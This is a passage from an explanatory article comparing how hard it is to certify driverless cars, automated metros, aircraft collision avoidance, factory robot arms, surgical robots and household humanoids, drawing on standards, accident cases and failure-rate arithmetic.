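The new rules also give the DMV more information to check the safety case later. Companies must report their mileage, system failures, immobilized cars and hard braking. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car commits a moving violation, and each notice is evidence against the claim that the car obeys traffic law. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, far less time than city staff sometimes waited during the San Francisco blackout.

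If new evidence weakens a company's safety case, the DMV can limit the company's fleet size, or where, how fast or in what weather its cars drive, without shutting down the whole service. The DMV's November order, for example, let Waymo keep operating on city streets.

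## Is driving easier to certify than other robot work?

A driverless car should be easier to certify than a household robot but harder than a metro train, because driving is more restricted than housework and much less restricted than running a metro. Driverless metro trains have carried passengers since 1983, when the French city of Lille opened the first line, according to Fraunhofer's *Driverless rail vehicles*. Regulators could approve them that early because metro trains run under such tight restrictions.

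An assessor can check that ordering by asking seven questions about each machine. Can the operator close off the place where it works? Are its rules written down? What does it have to perceive? Can it stop safely? How bad is a failure? How much operation can engineers measure? Is there a human record to compare it with?

### Trains with and without a closed track

A train can't steer, and the signaling system reserves a stretch of track for it and limits its speed, so a planner has little to do. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) found that most driverless trains had almost no autonomy, and that engineers often design these systems so that two trains physically can't collide.

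Rail engineers grade automation by the tasks the system takes over from staff. Britain's rail regulator, ORR, reproduces a table of these tasks from the standard IEC 62267. At the lower grades, a person watches the track. At the two highest, the system has to prevent collisions with obstacles and people, and when no staff are on board it also has to make sure nobody is caught between the train and the platform.

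These duties become manageable on a closed track. With platform doors and secured tunnels, engineers can disregard unexpected obstacles, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023). On Nuremberg's two driverless lines, cameras and radar monitor the platforms, and sensors detect anyone who enters the tunnel. Railway Pro's *Study* reported that the French operator RATP Dev counts more than 2,300 kilometers of fully automated metro worldwide, and that this total could double by 2030.

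The remaining danger is mostly at the platform edge. In January 2022, a platform door on Shanghai's Line 15 trapped a woman, and a driverless train struck and killed her. OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* (2022) attributes her death to a malfunction or an operational error, without establishing which. Stopping a train isn't always safe. One that catches fire in a tunnel should normally continue to the next station, where passengers can get out.

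Main railway lines have level crossings, animals and trespassers, and a train needs far more warning than a car. At 120 km/h, a freight train that brakes at 0.5 m/s² takes 1.1 kilometers to stop, compared with 79 meters for a car that brakes at 7 m/s². The train would have to detect a person 1.1 kilometers away and determine whether they are on its own track or the next one. If the tracks are 4 meters apart, they appear only 0.2 degrees apart at that distance.

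Gleirscher and colleagues use a target of at most one dangerous detection failure in 10 million hours for freight trains traveling no faster than 120 km/h. By the rule of three, testing this directly would take 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years for a single train. They therefore propose building the detector from three modules, each with one channel that uses a neural network and one that uses conventional image processing. The train treats the track as clear only if all six channels classify it as clear, and a statistical test checks whether the channels' errors are independent.

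On these assumptions, they calculate that the detector would meet the target even with cameras alone. The assumption that sensors fail independently is the weak point, as it was with cameras and lidar on cars, because fog can blind six cameras at once. The design depends on the sensors detecting their own loss of view. False alarms are a smaller problem on a railway than on a road. If each channel raised one every 1,000 hours, the train would stop needlessly about once a week, but the signaling system would keep the next train from running into it.

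The researchers also look for kinds of obstacle that the network can't recognize. They group images that the network treats alike into classes, then draw random obstacle images from a database until every class has turned up. If many images fit no class, they retrain the network. Finding every class takes 519 images on average if there are 100 equally common classes. But if one class makes up one image in 100,000, it takes at least 100,000 on average, so rare events are as hard to study on rails as on roads.

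Rail is not clearly ahead of driving in certification. In 2023, Gleirscher and colleagues wrote that standards for autonomous cars were more advanced than those for trains and aircraft, and they turned to UL 4600, the car industry's safety-case standard. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) called safety assurance for driverless trains on unrestricted track generally unsolved. Germany has since produced a specification, dated May 2025, for writing a railway ODD, which *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) cites.

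Some basic functions of automated trains are still at an early stage. A human driver usually notices when the train has hit something, and *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) describes a feasibility study for a system that would detect this automatically. Such a system would also need to interpret the impact correctly. Cruise's car in San Francisco registered an impact but mistook it for a side impact.

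### Aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The current version, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), works in three steps, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain:

1. It assumes that both aircraft will hold their present speed and direction, and calculates how soon and how closely they will pass.
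2. If they will pass too soon and too closely, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, allowing the pilot five seconds to respond, and picks the direction that separates the aircraft more.
3. It then chooses the gentlest maneuver in that direction that gives enough vertical separation.

Even this logic needs many extra rules, and a small change to one can affect the collision risk in ways that are hard to predict. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces handwritten rules with optimization. Engineers set penalties for collisions and needless alerts, and an algorithm works out the best advice for each situation.

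Aircraft collision avoidance is a small enough problem to check exhaustively because the system needs very few inputs. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, uses seven variables, including the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and both speeds, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). For horizontal maneuvers it chooses among five outputs: no action, or a weak or strong turn to either side. One variable is the previous advice, which has five possible values. If engineers divided each of the other six into 20 steps, there would be 320 million situations, and a computer checking 100,000 a second would finish in under an hour. A single camera image of a city street can vary in far more ways. Unlike pedestrians, most aircraft also broadcast their altitude and identity.

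The targets are equally specific. A risk ratio is the chance of a near collision when the system is used, divided by the chance when it isn't. The International Civil Aviation Organization requires a ratio of at most 0.18 against aircraft that lack such a system and 0.04 against aircraft that have one, according to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022). Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk about eightfold when only one aircraft has it. This gives a ratio of about 0.125, which meets the 0.18 target.

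Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet airliners at one mid-air collision in about 650 million flight hours. Jets fly more than 75 million hours a year, so confirming that rate would take 26 years of worldwide jet traffic without a collision. Engineers can still certify the collision-avoidance system because they can simulate enormous numbers of encounters and because the system is only a last safeguard. Flight planning and air traffic control have usually separated the aircraft already, and a pilot still flies the plane. The system is closer to the rule-based checker in a driverless car than to the whole automated driving system.

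A system can meet a precise specification and still fail to prevent a crash. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people, according to Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*. The airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, warned the crew of traffic about 20 seconds before the collision but didn't tell them to climb or descend. TCAS withholds such instructions below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending. Its designers set this limit to reduce needless alerts. Wagner (2026) said in a presentation to the NTSB, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, that the system "worked as designed".

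In the NTSB's simulations, the new system for airliners warned the crew eight seconds earlier. Lowering its limit to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90 percent. The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on placing helicopter routes near the runway approach and relying too much on pilots to see each other. As with a car's ODD, someone had to decide where the safeguard would apply, and the accident happened just outside those limits.

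### Factory arms

A factory can put a fence around a robot arm and cut its power when someone opens the gate. Where people and robots share a space, the assessor needs more detail, which the revised edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, supplies. The revision came out in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

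*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper can be deadly with a knife, so the company that installs it has to assess the whole task. If the design allows contact with people, the installer also has to measure the force and pressure on a person's body. City driving has no equivalent, because routinely bumping into pedestrians would be unacceptable at any speed.

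To avoid contact, the robot has to stop before a person can reach it. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) gives a formula for the distance this requires, based on ISO/TS 15066, a specification that the new ISO 10218 largely absorbed:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *b* + *m*

Here *v*ₕ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the human and the robot, *t*ᵣ is the time before the robot starts to brake, *t*ₛ is the time the robot takes to stop, *b* is its braking distance and *m* is the total margin. The margin covers errors in the measured positions and how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor reacts.

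Suppose the arm moves at 1 meter per second, starts braking after 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to stop.

- A person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 0.64 meters in those 0.4 seconds.
- The arm travels 0.10 meters before braking and 0.15 meters while braking.
- The margin is 0.20 meters.

The total is 1.09 meters. The reasoning resembles that behind the following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but here the assessor doesn't have to argue about how people behave. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) explains that when no sensor measures a person's speed, the specification fixes it at 1.6 meters per second, or 2.0 within half a meter of the robot. Someone jogging at 2.5 meters per second would add 0.36 meters. A factory can forbid running, which a city can't do on its sidewalks.

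Detecting a person is also much simpler in a factory than on a road. The usual device is a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when anything crosses it, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). Other factories use a laser scanner with two zones, as in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026). The robot slows as a person crosses the outer zone and stops when they enter the inner one. If the inner zone ends 1.1 meters from the robot and the outer zone ends at 2.1 meters, the robot moves at half speed when the person is 1.6 meters away.

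Neither device can tell a worker from a cart, and neither needs to, because a needless stop delays production by only a few seconds. A driverless car that stopped for every object near its path would never get down the street, so it has to classify each object it detects and predict where that object will go, and both estimates can be wrong.

Factories that want fewer stops have to give up some of this simplicity. Bricher and Müller used neural networks to locate people and their body parts, which shortened the work cycle by up to 15 percent compared with conventional safety equipment. They stress that theirs is not a certified safety system. If slow recognition delayed braking by 0.3 seconds in the example above, the person would cover another 0.48 meters and the arm another 0.30, and the required distance would grow to 1.87 meters.

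Conventional safety parts are simple enough that engineers can add up their failure rates. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) cite an emergency-stop design by their employer, Siemens, with a button, a controller and two switches that cut the power. Its combined failure rate is 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, or about one every 136 million hours. Nobody can derive such a figure for a network that recognizes pedestrians, because its errors depend on what it encounters.

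### Surgical robots

ISO 10218 excludes medical robots, which have their own rules. In most robotic surgery today, a surgeon moves the instruments from a console and makes every decision, so regulators assess the tool and the surgeon's training. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed 10,624 adverse event reports on such robots from 2000 to 2013. The reports covered 144 deaths but often didn't establish whether the robot had caused them.

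An autonomous surgical robot would have the advantage of working in a closed room with trained staff. But every patient's anatomy is different, and stopping doesn't make the patient safe when an artery is bleeding. In a 2025 experiment at Johns Hopkins University, a robot called SRT-H successfully clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of all eight gallbladders it was tested on, which were taken from pigs. With only eight trials, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 31 percent.

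Evidence of a surgical robot's safety would accumulate faster than it does for cars, because surgical harm is common enough to measure. Surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly three of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. About 1,000 robotic operations without such an injury would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the robot's injury rate is no higher. A clinical trial can be that large, and a surgeon could stand by to take over, as safety drivers do in test cars.

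### Household and humanoid robots

In a home, nobody can fence off the robot or train everyone who comes near it. Developers also have few finished standards to work with:

| Standard | Covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including household ones | 2014 edition, with a final draft of its replacement awaiting approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that have to balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026 |
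| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft in April 2026 |

The update of ISO 13482 covers hazards, risk assessment and different uses of a robot, and ISO's final draft also addresses physical contact between robots and people. But the update doesn't set limits, propose test methods or provide for enforcement, which the policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticizes in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). An assessor would have the same difficulty with IEEE 2846, which lists the assumptions a driverless car needs but not their values.

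ISO 25785-1 will help humanoids in factories first, because ISO limits the draft to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, not homes. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Factory limits don't simply carry over to homes because people of any age or ability may use a service robot, according to ISO's draft of ISO 25874. A grip that only hurts an adult worker could break a toddler's finger.

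China is moving faster on standards for humanoid robots. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed formulating at least 100 key standards by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). On December 2 it announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). These are still plans, so they don't yet give assessors anything to test against.

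A humanoid's worst problem is that it can't safely switch off. When a robot arm loses power, its brakes hold it in place, but a walking robot falls over. To stop safely, it has to keep balancing, so its software, sensors and motors must all keep working during the emergency. If the order to stop comes while one foot is in the air, the robot first has to finish the step. Stopping too abruptly can also knock it over.

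Ding and colleagues measured how quickly a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, stops when it loses communications while moving cubes in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 meters. They cut its communications in four ways, three times each, and in all 12 trials it came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but 12 successes still allow a failure rate of up to 22 percent. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response to someone crossing the light curtain at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 1.8 meters in that time, which is more than the width of the workspace, before adding the robot's own movement or any margin.

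They could calculate failure rates for the light curtain and the controller, but not for the balancing software, so the robot as a whole has no certified stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a neural network that continuously estimates whether the robot could still stop without falling. The network could trigger a stop before the robot loses its balance. But an assessor would also have to validate the network's estimate, which is a probability learned from data.

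Many new robots also run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" directly into movements. As with end-to-end driving, a reviewer has no written rules to inspect. In LIBERO-Plus, a 2025 test of such models on simulated household tasks, success fell from 95 percent to below 30 percent after modest changes, such as moving the camera or the robot's starting position. Newer models may do better, but a robot would meet changes like these in every kitchen. A separate program could limit the arm's speed and force, but it couldn't detect hazards such as scalding tea in the cup.

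### Which is harder?

Household robots are arguably harder to certify than self-driving cars, partly because homes have fewer agreed rules. Parents disagree about whether a six-year-old may carry a knife to the table, and no code settles what a robot should do if a child asks for one. Homes also have no equivalent of a police-reported crash. A robot that leaves a pill within a toddler's reach may cause harm hours later in another room, and nobody would record the robot's part in it.

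A lack of operating hours would be easier to fix. If 10,000 robots each worked two hours a day, they would accumulate 3 million hours in 150 days. If no serious injuries occurred, that would be enough to show a rate below one per million hours. But an assessor would have no human rate to compare it with, and hours spent folding laundry in an empty room would be little evidence of how safely a robot cooks beside a child.

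Erikk Cass of iMerit argues that humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in systems for collecting and learning from failures (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). His company sells data services to robot makers, so he has an interest in that view. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM, who has no such product to sell, argues in his presentation *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook balance and untrained users. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and also found that standards lag behind the technology.

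A household robot, however, usually has far less kinetic energy that could injure someone. A 2,000-kilogram car at 30 mph has about 180,000 joules, while a 30-kilogram robot moving at 1 meter per second has 15. Tens of millions of homes have robot vacuums, which bump into people's feet every day. Manufacturers don't have to prove that the vacuums recognize feet, because the bumps are harmless.

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of the robot company Physical Intelligence, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a robot that handles objects can often make a mistake, correct it and learn from it, which is much harder at driving speed. For example, a robot that drops a shirt can pick it up again.

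This argument is strong for small, slow machines but weaker for humanoids. If the 30-kilogram robot topples and its center of mass drops 0.7 meters, the fall releases about 206 joules, 14 times its kinetic energy when walking. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions would weigh eight times as much and fall twice as far, so its fall would release 16 times as much energy. In a 2025 essay, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum maker iRobot, advised people to stay at least three meters away from full-size walking robots. He doesn't expect regulators to certify them for spaces shared with people until someone builds a much safer design.

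A humanoid robot with strong arms can be dangerous even if it doesn't fall. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, the former head of product safety at Figure, an American maker of humanoids, alleged that its robots could fracture a human skull and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations.

Low energy also protects people only from physical contact with the robot. Even a light, slow arm can turn on a gas burner or hand someone the wrong medicine, and stopping the arm afterward would not undo the mistake. A maker could rule out use around stoves, medicines and small children, much as a car company rules out driving in snow, and the robot would then be easier to certify than a car. But a humanoid sold to do any chore in any home is harder to certify than a robotaxi, because its assessor has no agreed rules, measure of harm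 or human benchmark.

| Question | Driverless car | Metro on closed track | Aircraft collision avoidance | Factory arm | Autonomous surgical robot | General household humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the operator close off the place? | Partly, by map and weather | Yes | No, but controllers keep aircraft apart | Yes | Yes, but every patient differs | No |
| Are the rules written? | Mostly, with gaps | Yes | Yes, very precisely | Yes | Partly, in medical guidelines | Hardly any |
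| What must it perceive? | Road users, signs, signals and road surface | People at the platform edge or on the track | Position and movement of nearby aircraft | Whether anything has crossed a boundary | Tissue, blood vessels and instruments | People, pets and everything it handles |
| Is stopping safe? | Usually, but less so on a freeway | Usually, but not during a tunnel fire | Aircraft can't stop | Usually | Not during bleeding | Often, but it may fall |
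| How bad is a failure? | Can kill several people | Can kill many people | Can kill hundreds | Can kill a worker | Can kill a patient | Often minor, occasionally fatal |
| How much exposure can engineers measure? | Hundreds of millions of miles at Waymo | Decades of service | Over 75 million flight hours a year | Long production records | A few experiments | Very little |
| Is there a human record? | Yes, after adjustments | Yes, from trains with drivers | Collision rates without the system | Workplace injury records | Complication rates by operation | None that is comparable |
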